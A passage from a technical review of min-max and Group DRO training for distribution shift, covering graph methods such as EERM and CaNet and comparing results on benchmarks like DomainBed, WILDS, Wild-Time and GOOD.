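Suppose one editor leaves the graph of six papers as it is and another deletes the link between papers 3 and 4. Over all six papers, the model that averages neighbours has a risk of 0.17 on the first graph and 1.5 on the second, so its mean risk is 0.83 and the variance is 0.44. A model that ignores all links and predicts each paper's own feature has a risk of 1.5 on both graphs, so its variance is zero. The model that uses the links has the lower objective if $\beta$ is above 0.67. Below that, the variance penalty gives the model that ignores them the lower objective, although the links help to predict these labels.

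### Assumptions and memory

The theory behind EERM makes two assumptions. First, each ego-graph contains information that predicts the label equally well in every environment and determines the label up to independent noise. Second, the relation between the label and everything else in the ego-graph can change arbitrarily. Under these assumptions, Wu, Yan and colleagues prove that a model solves the min-max problem over all environments if its representation keeps all of the stable information and has the same relation to the label in every environment. This guarantee covers far more than mixtures of training environments, but only because the assumptions exclude every case where no stable predictor exists.

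The theorem concerns real environments, but the algorithm trains the GNN only on edited copies of one graph. The editors change links but not node features. If users in a new region have different profiles, no edited graph contains those profiles, although the edits do change which existing profiles reach a node. EERM is therefore easier to justify when the expected change is in the graph's structure.

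The editors' scores take a lot of memory because their number grows with the square of the number of nodes. Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, has about 389 million ordered pairs. At four bytes each, one editor's scores take 1.6 gigabytes. Training with the Adam optimiser also stores a gradient and two running averages for each score, which raises the total to 6.2 gigabytes per editor, or 18.7 for three. Wu, Nie and colleagues ran out of memory when they trained EERM on Pubmed with a 16-gigabyte graphics card. The whole arXiv network, with 169,343 papers, would need about 115 gigabytes for one editor's scores alone.

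Restricting the edits to node pairs that are already close together, or to a random sample of node pairs, would reduce memory use but also the range of virtual environments. Wu, Yan and colleagues mention that other graph generators could replace their editors.

### When editing changes the label

Step 3 of EERM compares predictions on the edited graph with the original labels. This is correct only if the edits don't affect the true label. In a molecule, deleting a single bond can turn a toxic compound into a harmless one. In a social network, a person who loses all sporty friends may also lose interest in sport. The GNN would then learn from wrong labels, and training could push the editors toward such edits because they make the risks differ.

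Similar doubts apply to other methods that alter graphs for training. *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2022) warns that these changes tend to disturb the stable features, so the user loses control over the distribution of the altered data.

Yu, Liang and He responded to the problem in 2023 with LiSA, which builds the virtual environments from subgraphs that still predict the original label, rather than by adding and deleting links freely. This rules out the crudest errors, such as deleting the toxic part of a molecule. But a subgraph may predict the label only because it contains a shortcut, and in the training data it predicts the label just as well as one that contains the real cause.

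In *Enhancing Distribution and Label Consistency for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the objection to subgraphs in general. They argue that an extracted subgraph is a modified graph and may not keep a consistent relation to the label. Their method uses a single modifier to produce both the altered graphs and the part that should determine the label, and adds a term to preserve information about the label.

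*Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps all nodes and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 instead of either keeping or deleting it. An atom or bond that carries both relevant and irrelevant information can then count in part. Partial weights reduce the error when the model's predictions are uncertain, but they don't identify which information is relevant.

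None of these remedies can confirm the true label of an altered graph. Where experts know which edits are harmless, allowing only those is safer. A chemist may be able to name parts of a molecule that don't affect the property in question, and a platform's operators may know that some links come from automatic suggestions. Without such knowledge, allowing only a few edits per node limits the damage.

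### Inferring environments for nodes

Another approach leaves the graph intact and infers an environment for each node. Wu, Nie and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a user likes basketball. Having friends who love sport predicts this in any network. Having young friends predicts it well in a university network, where both young people and basketball players are common, but much less well on LinkedIn. A GNN trained mostly on university data learns to use both signals.

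Their method, CaNet, doesn't need to know which users belong to a university. It assumes $K$ hidden environments and works within each layer of the GNN:

1. An estimator takes the node's current vector and returns a probability for each of the $K$ environments.
2. Random noise turns these probabilities into $K$ shares that sum to 1.
3. The layer contains $K$ versions of message passing, each with its own parameters. The node's next vector combines their results in proportion to the shares.
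4. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, on probabilities that depart from $1/K$.

The penalty keeps the inferred environments from following each node's neighbourhood too closely. Without it, all nodes with young friends could end up in one environment, where the shortcut works perfectly. But if the penalty is too strong, every node gets the same environment probabilities, and the environments contain no information.

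CaNet needs far less memory than EERM because its memory use grows with the number of links (44,338 in Pubmed) instead of the number of node pairs. But CaNet doesn't minimise the highest risk, so neither of the guarantees for min-max training applies. One could assign each node to its most probable environment and train with Group DRO on the resulting masks, but the environments would then change during training and have the same weakness as the difficulty bins for mathematics problems.

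With two layers, CaNet's estimator also uses information only from within two steps of a node. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Expand Horizon*, found that CaNet got worse on two citation networks as they added layers. They attribute this to over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors of all nodes alike. Their method infers one environment from the surroundings at each distance and another from the whole graph. For the whole graph, it uses a form of attention that lets every node draw directly on every other node, with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of nodes.

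More recent work looks for causes of failure other than missing environments. *CGRL* (2026) reports that a GNN's internal vectors become unstable under distribution shift, and proposes a method that separates the stable structure within a class from interference between classes. It leaves efficient training on large graphs to future work.

### Recorded or inferred environments

Researchers disagree about how useful recorded environments are for graphs. Wu, Nie and colleagues found in experiments that labels such as the publication year may not give the GNN enough information to learn stable relations. Gui, Liu and colleagues argue that such labels are often available and, with a method designed for graphs, more useful than many believe. They add that generalising without any extra information is impossible in theory.

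Part of the disagreement comes from the different tasks. LECI works with many separate graphs, and a scaffold describes a whole graph. In a citation network, the year describes one paper, while its ego-graph contains papers from many years. Two papers from 2015 can have very different ego-graphs if one cites old papers and the other cites only recent work. The recorded year may be too coarse, but that is a reason to refine the environments, for example by also using the average age of the cited papers.

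Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data alone can't reveal which features are stable, which is another reason to prefer recorded information. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* describes generalisation on graphs as fundamentally harder than on ordinary data. An inferred environment is therefore a hypothesis about the data. A simple test is to compare it with any variable that was not used to infer it, such as region or date. If the two are unrelated, there is little reason to expect the inferred environments to resemble those at deployment.

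### Dynamic graphs

In a dynamic graph, nodes and links appear, change and disappear. The direct way to apply min-max training is to divide time into windows, build a snapshot for each window from the data available by then, and treat each window as an environment. The loss in a window covers the nodes that need a prediction at that time.

The same node can appear in several windows. For example, an active Reddit user may contribute to every month of the training data. The months then look more alike than they would if each had different users, and the highest risk over months may understate the risk for new users. Reporting the loss separately for new and returning nodes shows whether this is a problem.

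What a link indicates about a node can also change over time. *Stable Prediction on Graphs with Agnostic Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of citations to the paper that introduced LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences. Early papers that cited it were mostly about language processing, while later ones came from many fields. By contrast, citing a survey about graphs remains a good sign that a paper is about graphs. The proposed method divides the training graph into environments, estimates how important each neighbour is for the prediction in each environment, and gives less weight to neighbours whose importance varies between environments.

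Windows have sharp boundaries, but many changes are gradual. *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (2026) gives the example of researchers who slowly move from one field to another. Its method infers a time-dependent probability distribution over environments and samples many slightly different environments from it. This gives training a smoother range of conditions than a few windows would. The sampled environments still come from a model of past changes, so they can't be expected to include a sudden break. The closure of a dark market was such a break in Elliptic, a series of Bitcoin transaction snapshots. Wu, Yan and colleagues found that both ERM and EERM got worse at detecting illicit transactions after it.

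A model can also adapt after deployment. *Temporal Memory-Aware Online Test-Time Adaptation on Dynamic Graphs* (2026) compares training and test snapshots of interactions on Wikipedia, Reddit and an online course platform, finds clear differences, and adapts the model at test time. Adaptation doesn't require the new environment to lie within the range of the old ones, but the model must first receive data from it. A team can therefore use min-max training to protect the model in the first weeks, then adapt it as data arrive. True labels often arrive late, so the team also needs a way to detect failures without them. *Test-time GNN Model Evaluation on Dynamic Graphs* (2025) addresses this problem, building on earlier work that estimated a GNN's performance on unlabelled static graphs.

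### Recommender graphs

A recommender system can represent users and products as nodes, with a link for every purchase. The model predicts which links will appear next, so each example is a user-product pair. The masks therefore apply to pairs, and each pair belongs to the environment of its user or its date. The links used for message passing must exclude the purchases to be predicted, or the input will contain the answer.

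Products do not belong to any user group. If a man and a woman buy the same book, their nodes are two steps apart, so in a two-layer model each affects the other's predictions. Separating the groups completely would require a separate copy of every product for each group. This is unrealistic if the deployed system will pool all purchases, so the groups should normally share the same product nodes.

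Zhang, Tong and colleagues create environments by selecting nodes unevenly. From one graph of users and products, they might form one subgraph in which most users are men and another in which most are women. They then penalise the variance of the losses between the subgraphs, much as V-REx does. Suppose one subgraph contains 400 men and 100 women, and the other has the reverse. If the users' ego-graphs stayed the same, mixtures of the two subgraphs would cover every share of men from 20 to 80 per cent. Mixtures of an all-male and an all-female subgraph would cover every share from 0 to 100 per cent, so min-max training on those two would give a broader guarantee.

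Time periods are the better choice of environment when the business itself changes. Zhang, Tong and colleagues also used data from an annual sales festival, where the links between users and products shifted as the promotion strategy changed. Treating the days before, during and after past festivals as environments would prepare a model for a different mix of these phases. If the next festival will promote products in a new way, a small trial beforehand would provide some data from the new environment.

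## Tests on unseen environments with images, text and tables

In the main benchmark tests on unseen environments, Group DRO did no better than well-tuned ERM. Its clear gains were on groups already in the training data. The best evidence for the min-max objective on unseen environments comes from random forests that predict house prices. The weight these results deserve depends on how the researchers split the data, chose the settings and measured the worst environment.

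### Holding out whole environments

A test on unseen environments must keep every example from the test environments out of training. If the examples are patients from different hospitals, a random split puts some patients from every hospital in the training data, so the test only measures accuracy on new patients in known hospitals. The split should instead keep each environment whole. With 20 hospitals, for example, 12 could be used for training, 4 for choosing settings such as the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, and 4 for the reported result.

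A team that chooses settings using data from the training hospitals will favour settings that suit those hospitals, but using data from the test hospitals will make the reported accuracy too high.

The same example can also appear in several environments. In Rotated MNIST, each environment contains handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, and the usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits each time. The training data therefore includes the test digits at other angles. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treats this as a leak and uses different digits for each angle. The same problem arises when each hospital is an environment and a patient has visited two of them.

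Four environments are too few to split into separate sets for training, validation and testing. Instead, one can hide one environment for the test and choose the settings by leaving out each of the other three in turn. For each candidate setting, this means training three models, each on two environments, and averaging their accuracy on the environments left out. One then trains a final model on all three with the best setting. With 20 candidate settings and each environment hidden once, this takes 244 training runs, compared with 80 when choosing settings on held-out examples from the training environments.

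Leaving one environment out for validation works poorly when there are only two training environments. Each model then trains on a single environment, where min-max training and ERM are identical, so the results can't be used to choose settings for Group DRO.

When the environments are time periods, the model may train only on data from before the test period. A team could train on data from 2015 to 2020, choose settings on 2021, retrain on everything up to 2021 and report the result for 2022. A single split tests only one year, so it's worth repeating the test with earlier cut-off dates. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a streaming version that tests the current model on the next few periods, records its average and worst accuracy, then moves forward in time and repeats.

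A model may have low accuracy in a new environment because of the shift or because the environment is harder. To check which, in *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) replaced some of the training data with examples from the test distribution and tested on the rest of those examples. On satellite images, ERM's accuracy in the worst region was 48.6 per cent with test-distribution examples in the training data and 32.3 per cent without them. Most of that 16-point gap is therefore due to the shift.

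### Noise in the worst-case score

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent in each of ten test environments, with 100 test examples in each. The standard error of each measured accuracy is 4 points, so the lowest of the ten measurements will average about 74 per cent. With 1,000 examples per environment, it would average about 78 per cent.

This error can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model has a true accuracy of 84 per cent in nine environments and 76 per cent in the tenth. Its true worst accuracy is 4 points below the first model's, but its lowest measured accuracy averages about 75 per cent, one point above the first model's. This happens because a low measurement in any of the ten environments can reduce the first model's score, while the second model's score depends mainly on one environment. Noise therefore lowers the measured worst accuracy more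 for models that are equally accurate everywhere, which min-max training tends to produce.

Choosing the best of many settings has the opposite effect. If 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent in each of ten validation environments, and their errors are independent, the highest of the 20 worst-case scores will be about 78 per cent. On new data, the chosen setting's worst-case score will be about 74 per cent again, so the score can drop 4 points from validation to test without any shift.

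One remedy is to split the examples of each test environment in half, use the first halves to find the environment with the lowest accuracy, and measure accuracy on that environment's second half. In the example with ten equal environments, this gives 80 per cent on average. The estimate can still be too high if the environment chosen this way isn't the worst one. Another remedy is to replace the minimum with a low percentile. For a dataset of Amazon reviews with 2,586 reviewers, Koh and colleagues report the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, since the lowest accuracy would probably be mostly due to chance.

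Chance in tuning also adds noise to the results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new random settings, initial weights and data splits. Their error margins therefore include variation from the search for settings, unlike margins based only on repeated training with fixed settings.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. The first version, from 2020, contained nine methods and seven image datasets. Each dataset is divided into environments, which they call domains. Depending on the dataset, the domains differ in the angle or colour of digits, the style of image (such as photograph or cartoon), the collection the images came from, or the wildlife camera that took them. For each dataset, they hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings of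 each method per test domain and trained 45,900 networks in total.

They chose among the settings in three ways. The table shows the average test accuracy over all datasets.

| Where the settings were chosen | ERM | Group DRO | Range of all nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 65.5–67.2% |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8% | 61.8% | 61.1–64.7% |
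| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 68.2–69.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the selection rules. The choice of rule made a larger difference, moving ERM's average by 5.1 points, or by only 2 points without the coloured digits. On those digits, ERM scored 52.0, 34.2 and 58.5 per cent under the three rules, and IRM scored 51.8, 36.3 and 70.2 per cent. IRM therefore beat ERM by 11.7 points when settings were chosen on the test domain, but was about level with it when they were chosen on the training domains.

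Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider model selection on the test domain a valid benchmark, because it uses labels that wouldn't be available in practice. They include it to show how much results might improve with better selection, and they evaluate each setting on the test domain only once. They also argue that a method is incomplete unless its inventors say how to choose its settings.

Group DRO's deficit comes mainly from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7 per cent against ERM's 41.2 per cent when models were selected on the training domains. Over the other six datasets, Group DRO was only 0.4 points behind with the same selection method, and 0.6 points ahead when models were selected on the test domain. The DomainNet result may be because one of its domains stays difficult however much weight it gets, like the noisy environments discussed earlier. The averages are therefore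 good evidence that Group DRO rarely helped, but weak evidence that it generally does harm.

ERM beat the best previously published results on four datasets. On Office-Home, it reached 67.5 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for the best earlier method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this is due to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning. They note that the same changes might also improve rival methods. Earlier reports of progress over ERM may be partly due to weak ERM baselines.

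DomainBed reports averages over test domains, but min-max training is meant to protect the worst one. Thopalli and colleagues used the same software, and their results allow a comparison on the hardest hidden domain in each dataset. Their variant of GroupDRO, called GroupDRO++, replaces the given domains with clusters of images.

| Dataset | Hardest hidden domain | ERM | Group DRO | GroupDRO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
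| PACS | Sketches | 79.3% ± 1.0 | 78.3% ± 2.0 | 81.2% ± 0.6 |
| VLCS | LabelMe photographs | 64.3% ± 0.9 | 63.4% ± 0.9 | 67.3% ± 0.8 |
| OfficeHome | Clip art | 52.4% ± 0.3 | 52.7% ± 1.0 | 54.4% ± 0.2 |
| TerraIncognita | Camera location 46 | 35.7% ± 3.9 | 36.4% ± 2.1 | 37.2% ± 0.6 |

On TerraIncognita, Group DRO scored 2.9 points below ERM on average over the hidden domains, but 0.7 points above it on the hardest one. Across the four datasets, the two methods differed by at most one point on the hardest domain, and neither was consistently ahead. Most of Group DRO's disadvantage therefore disappears when only the hardest domain is counted, but it shows no benefit there either. GroupDRO++ scored 1.5 to 3 points higher than ERM, although the difference on TerraIncognita is well within the margin of error.

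### WILDS

Many DomainBed tests are artificial, since few people who need to classify cartoons would train only on photographs and paintings. Koh and colleagues therefore assembled WILDS from ten datasets in which the shifts occur in real applications. Group DRO performed poorly on WILDS. These results don't come from critics of the method, since three of the WILDS researchers, Koh, Sagawa and Liang, had also worked on the 2019 paper that introduced the standard Group DRO algorithm.

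WILDS contains tests on new environments, tests on known groups, and mixtures of both. Koh and colleagues chose settings using a validation set that also differs in distribution from the training data. For the wildlife photographs, for instance, the training, validation and test images come from separate sets of cameras. The scores in the table are percentages, except for PovertyMap, where they are correlations between predicted and actual wealth.

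| Dataset and task | Test environments | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species | New cameras | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 |
| Camelyon17, tumours | New hospital | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |
| RxRx1, genetic changes in cells | New experimental batches | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 23.0 ± 0.3 |
| GlobalWheat, heads of wheat | New places and times | 51.2 ± 1.8 | 47.9 ± 2.0 |
| FMoW, land use | New years, known regions | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 |
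| PovertyMap, wealth | New countries, both town and country | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |
| Amazon, ratings | New reviewers | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 |
| Py150, code completion | New code repositories | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 65.9 ± 0.1 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Known groups only | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 |

Group DRO scored below ERM in every test with new environments, including the one on the tenth dataset, a set of molecular graphs. The gap is large for the wildlife cameras and cell images, but smaller than the variation between runs for Camelyon17 and Amazon.

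CivilComments is the only clear success for Group DRO, and its test contains only groups that were present in training. Even this improvement may not come from minimising the maximum loss over groups. CORAL and IRM also improved on ERM, reaching 65.6 and 66.3 per cent, and Koh and colleagues attribute this to the way the two methods were implemented, which showed the model examples from small groups more often. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, reweighting the groups worked slightly better than Group DRO on this dataset.

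Results on the satellite images show that a model can have a problem that appears only in a new environment. In one comparison, ERM's accuracy on later images was 55.3 per cent in the Americas and 32.8 per cent in Africa. According to Koh and colleagues, the gap between regions appeared only when the images also came from new years. In the training years, a method that gives more weight to the region with the highest risk would therefore have had little basis for giving Africa more weight.

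Results on Camelyon17 show how unreliable a test on one new hospital can be. ERM's standard deviation between runs was 6.4 points. Thopalli and colleagues, using a different set-up, reported 82.3 per cent for ERM on the same dataset, 12 points more than Koh and colleagues. That gap is much larger than the 1.9 points between ERM and Group DRO.

WILDS and DomainBed also lead to different advice on choosing settings. Koh and colleagues found that validation on new environments gave equal or better test results than validation on held-out examples from the training environments. In DomainBed, validation on a left-out domain gave worse results. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of environments may explain this. WILDS has 323 wildlife cameras, while DomainBed datasets have only a few domains, which can differ greatly. Reserving some environments for choosing settings makes sense when there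 are dozens of similar ones, but removing one of three or four changes the training data so much that the validation result may poorly predict the final model's performance.

Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only datasets on which the shift clearly lowered ERM's performance. They left out Yelp reviews from new users and periods, for example, because ERM's performance hardly fell there. WILDS can therefore show whether a method helps after a serious drop, but not how often such drops happen.

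### Future time periods

Wild-Time tests models on later periods than those in the training data, although the later periods may resemble earlier ones. It contains five datasets and six tasks, including recognising gender in American school portraits, sorting news headlines by topic and predicting from medical codes whether a hospital patient will die. Models trained with ERM were 98.0 per cent accurate on portraits from the training years and 79.5 per cent accurate on those from later decades.

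To apply Group DRO, Yao and colleagues formed environments from overlapping windows of time. For example, five years of data with a three-year window give three environments: years 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. The table shows the average result over all test periods and the result in the worst period.

| Task | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst period | Group DRO, worst period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
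| School portraits | 79.5% | 77.1% | 63.1% | 61.0% |
| Land use in satellite images | 54.1% | 43.9% | 46.0% | 36.6% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 61.3% | 56.1% | 59.5% | 53.1% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 72.9% | 76.9% | 65.8% | 71.4% |
| Topics of news headlines | 70.4% | 69.5% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| Fields of research papers | 45.9% | 39.1% | 44.1% | 37.2% |

Group DRO did worse than ERM on five of the six tasks, both on average and in the worst period. It did better on the sixth, predicting deaths, but that lead is uncertain because ERM's average there had a standard deviation of 9 points over three runs. The hospital data for this task give dates only in three-year blocks, and training covered two of them, so Group DRO had at most two environments to train on.

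Steady drift would explain part of these failures, because it makes older periods misleading. The overlapping windows add to the problem. With five equally large years and three-year windows, the latest year makes up at most a third of any mixture of the environments, so training cannot concentrate on it. On the research papers, continuing to train on each new period raised the average to 50.3 per cent, 4.4 points above ERM and 11.3 above Group DRO. This supports giving more weight to recent data when a field changes gradually.

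The 10-point loss on satellite images probably has another cause. Eight of the 13 methods compared scored between 43.9 and 45.0 per cent on this task. They are Group DRO, IRM, four methods for continual training and two that first learn from unlabelled images. Methods this different are unlikely to have the same weakness, so something in how these eight were trained may account for most of the loss.

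Yao and colleagues chose settings using held-out examples from the training periods, which favoured models that fit past data. Validating on the last training period would have matched the final test more closely. ERM had the same disadvantage, but it has fewer settings to get wrong.

### Random forests on unseen counties

Freni and colleagues avoid many of the difficulties of training neural networks by applying the min-max objective to random forests. A regression tree divides the inputs into regions, such as districts with a median income above some threshold, and predicts a single value for each region. In an ordinary tree, this value is the average label. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each built from a random sample of the data.

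The recommended method builds an ordinary forest, then keeps each tree's regions and recalculates the tree's values together to minimise the highest risk over the training environments. For squared error this problem is convex, so standard software can find the best values for the given regions. The method doesn't need weights that react to the losses during training.

In one simulation with three environments, the mean integrated squared error of the predictions, relative to the ideal min-max solution, was 2.25 for the min-max forest, 4.48 for magging with forests, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for a neural network trained with Group DRO. These figures measure how well each method solves the training problem, but not how well it performs in environments outside it.

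In the simulation with two slopes described earlier, recalculating the forest's values reduced its worst risk on fresh data from 24.88 for the ordinary forest to 16.75 for the min-max forest. The lowest achievable worst risk was 16.58. The min-max forest had a higher pooled risk, 13.65 compared with 12.82, and took 1.03 seconds to fit instead of 0.08. A more thorough version that also chooses the regions by their effect on the worst risk took 39 seconds and reached a worst risk of 16.54, which is no real improvement.

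Further simulations varied the number of environments from two to eight. When only the relation between inputs and label changed, magging and the min-max forest performed about equally well. When the distribution of inputs changed too, the min-max forest had the lowest worst-case risk for every number of environments, and magging no longer reliably beat an ordinary forest. All these tests covered only mixtures of the training environments.

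The test on real data did use new environments. The task was to predict median house values in 20,640 Californian districts from the 1990 census, with counties as environments. The six inputs include income and the age and size of the houses, but not location. Districts with the same inputs can therefore have different prices in different counties, which is concept shift. Freni and colleagues divided the 25 largest counties into five groups of neighbours, trained on 20 counties and tested on the other five. The table shows the highest mean squared error among the five test counties.

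| Hidden counties | Linear regression | Ordinary forest | Group DRO network | Min-max forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 11.978 | 1.269 | 1.351 | 1.180 |
| Group II | 0.605 | 0.525 | 0.919 | 0.653 |
| Group III | 1.226 | 0.765 | 1.005 | 0.586 |
| Group IV | 0.962 | 0.785 | 1.366 | 0.758 |
| Group V | 0.714 | 0.508 | 0.768 | 0.490 |

The min-max forest had the lowest worst error in four of the five groups. Its worst error was lower than the ordinary forest's by 23 per cent in group III, 7 per cent in group I and 3 to 4 per cent in groups IV and V, and three of these four improvements were statistically significant. In group II, its worst error was 24 per cent higher. Averaged over the five groups, it was about 5 per cent lower.

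Freni and colleagues suggest that group II was different because its counties are relatively easy to predict, so they don't determine the worst risk. A model can therefore give up some accuracy on easy counties to do better on difficult ones. Three counties around San Francisco were consistently among the hardest.

They also drew 200 random sets of five test counties, and the min-max forest had the lower worst error in 126 of them. Their statistical test gives a probability of 0.0001 for such a result by chance. But the test treats the sets as independent, and if they come from the same 25 counties, about seven in ten pairs of sets share at least one county. A difficult county can then decide the result of every set that contains it. The result still favours the min-max forest, but less strongly than the probability suggests.

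### When the objective helped, and why it often failed

The results differ most by whether the test groups occurred in training. Group DRO gained 14 points on CivilComments, where they did, but nothing on the new cameras, hospitals and batches in WILDS. This agrees with the mixture theorem, which covers only new proportions of the training groups. However, min-max training doesn't always fail outside its guarantee, as the house-price results show.

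Even with known groups, the gain depends on how well the groups describe the shift. Madras and Zemel compared Group DRO with eight other methods on unusual images. On Waterbirds, where the groups define the shift exactly, Group DRO's AUC was 0.14 higher than that of the next-best method. On the ordinary photographs described earlier, it did little or no better than simply reweighting the environments. They conclude that partly artificial datasets such as Waterbirds may exaggerate the benefit of methods that use environments.

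Having many training environments isn't enough for Group DRO to do well on unseen ones. It lost 7 points on iWildCam, which had 245 training cameras, compared with 20 training counties in the house-price data. Cameras with few photographs give noisy estimates of risk, and the background at a new camera may not resemble any of the old ones. The counties, by contrast, all come from one state and one census.

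Four other explanations for the failures don't blame the min-max objective itself:

- **Poor environment labels.** Thopalli and colleagues argue that the supplied domains are the wrong groups for training, although the better results with their clusters may partly come from the changed loss.
- **The network and its training.** In one of Freni and colleagues' simulations, all environments had the same distribution, so ERM and min-max training had the same ideal solution. The Group DRO network still did worst, while the min-max forest matched the ordinary forest. On the house prices, the network even lost to linear regression in three of the five groups. The main comparisons don't include the same network trained with ERM, which would show how much of the loss is due to the network.
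- **Overfitting.** A network that fits every training example has almost no training risk left to compare. In the simulations, each region of a tree had to contain at least 15 or 30 examples, which makes it hard for a forest to memorise individual labels.
- **No room for improvement.** Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether it is reasonable to expect a network trained on realistic photographs to recognise cartoons. ERM may already be close to the limit on some datasets. It isn't on Camelyon17, where an ensemble of three networks by Thopalli and colleagues reached 94.6 per cent and their best ERM model 85.2 per cent.

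DomainBed, WILDS and Wild-Time also date from 2020 to 2022 and use networks such as ResNet-50 for images and DistilBERT for text, which are tiny by today's standards. A larger pretrained model may already have learned the features that a new environment requires, which would help both ERM and Group DRO. It can also fit small training sets more easily, which would reduce the effect of the environment weights. Rankings from these smaller networks don't show which effect is stronger.

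If Group DRO does worse than ERM on a team's own data from a new environment, the team can narrow down the cause. It can add a small labelled sample from that environment to the training data as an additional environment, retrain with each method, and test both models on other examples from the same environment. If Group DRO now does better than ERM, the original training environments probably didn't cover the shift. If it still does worse, the team should first check for overfitting, noisy risk estimates and badly chosen settings.

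## Tests on unseen environments with graphs

Group DRO and ERM perform almost equally well on graphs from unseen environments. The main evidence comes from GOOD, a benchmark that Gui and colleagues published in 2022. Group DRO scored higher than ERM in about two thirds of the benchmark's tests with a shift, but the difference was usually smaller than the variation between runs. Three studies from 2026 show in more detail where graph models fail. Only one used Group DRO for training, and it tested on groups already in the training data.

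### What GOOD measures

The GOOD benchmark contains 11 datasets, six with graph-level tasks and five with node-level tasks. Three of the graph-level datasets contain molecules. The other three contain coloured digits, sentences represented as grammar trees, and artificial graphs labelled by their motif, a small pattern joined to a base shape. The node-level datasets cover two citation networks, Twitch users, university web pages and one artificial graph.

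Gui and colleagues chose one or two environment variables, such as publication year or molecule size, for each dataset, for a total of 17. For each variable they built three versions of the data: one with covariate shift, one with concept shift and one with no shift. This gives 51 versions, 34 of them with a shift. The covariate versions test on new values of the variable, and the concept versions test on a new relation between the variable and the label.

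The tests compared ten methods: ERM, Group DRO, V-REx, IRM, two methods that make features similar across environments, and four methods for graphs. Some methods work for only one type of task, so each version has results for eight or nine of the ten. Each result is an average over 3 to 10 runs.

The shifts range from mild to severe. When ERM predicted whether molecules inhibit HIV, its AUC was 0.837 for molecules of familiar sizes and 0.599 for those of new sizes. On arXiv papers, its accuracy was 72.7 per cent for familiar years and 71.1 per cent for new ones, so there was little lost accuracy to recover.

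### Group DRO against ERM

Group DRO had the best result in 8 of the 34 shifted versions, V-REx in 7 and IRM in 3. If all methods were equally good, each would win about four by chance, so eight wins are modest evidence for Group DRO. But some of these wins are tiny. On one citation network, Group DRO scored 64.62 per cent and ERM scored 64.60.

The table compares the two methods for each kind of environment and gives standard deviations across runs. Higher scores are better. For molecules, the score is the AUC multiplied by 100.

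| Environments | Shift | ERM | Group DRO | Difference exceeds both deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication year, arXiv | Covariate | 71.08 ± 0.23 | 71.15 ± 0.20 | No |
| Publication year, arXiv | Concept | 67.32 ± 0.24 | 67.45 ± 0.15 | No |
| Number of links, arXiv | Covariate | 58.91 ± 0.23 | 59.08 ± 0.16 | No |
| Number of links, arXiv | Concept | 62.99 ± 0.20 | 62.88 ± 0.24 | No |
| User language, Twitch | Covariate | 48.95 ± 3.19 | 47.20 ± 0.44 | No |
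| User language, Twitch | Concept | 57.32 ± 0.18 | 60.27 ± 0.62 | Yes |
| University, web pages | Covariate | 14.29 ± 3.24 | 17.20 ± 0.76 | No |
| University, web pages | Concept | 27.83 ± 0.76 | 28.14 ± 1.12 | No |
| Molecule size, HIV | Covariate | 59.94 ± 2.86 | 58.98 ± 1.84 | No |
| Molecule size, HIV | Concept | 63.26 ± 2.47 | 61.37 ± 2.79 | No |
| Scaffold, HIV | Covariate | 69.58 ± 1.99 | 70.64 ± 1.72 | No |
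| Scaffold, HIV | Concept | 72.33 ± 1.04 | 73.64 ± 0.86 | Yes |
| Sentence length | Covariate | 81.30 ± 0.35 | 81.35 ± 0.54 | No |
| Sentence length | Concept | 72.43 ± 0.48 | 71.86 ± 0.23 | Yes, ERM is ahead |

Group DRO did better than ERM in 22 of the 34 shifted versions and worse in 12. The difference was larger than both methods' standard deviations in only four versions, all with concept shift. Group DRO did better in three of these, the third being a dataset of molecules grouped by size, with 128 laboratory tests.

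The standard deviation describes how much results vary from one trained model to another. An average over ten runs varies about a third as much, so some of the smaller differences may be real. The 0.17-point gain for the number of links could be one of them, but a gain that small hardly matters in practice.

Two of the results look better than they are. The university test has only 126 web pages, so Group DRO's lead of 2.9 points comes from fewer than four pages. Guessing among the five types of page would score 20 per cent, more than either method did. On Twitch, the task is to predict whether a user streams mature content. Both methods scored below 50 per cent for new languages, which is no better than guessing.

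Still, Group DRO did less badly in these tests than in WILDS, where it did worse than ERM in every test with new environments, including the one on molecules. This may be partly because Gui and colleagues merged molecules with similar scaffolds or sizes into larger environments, which makes the estimated risks less noisy.

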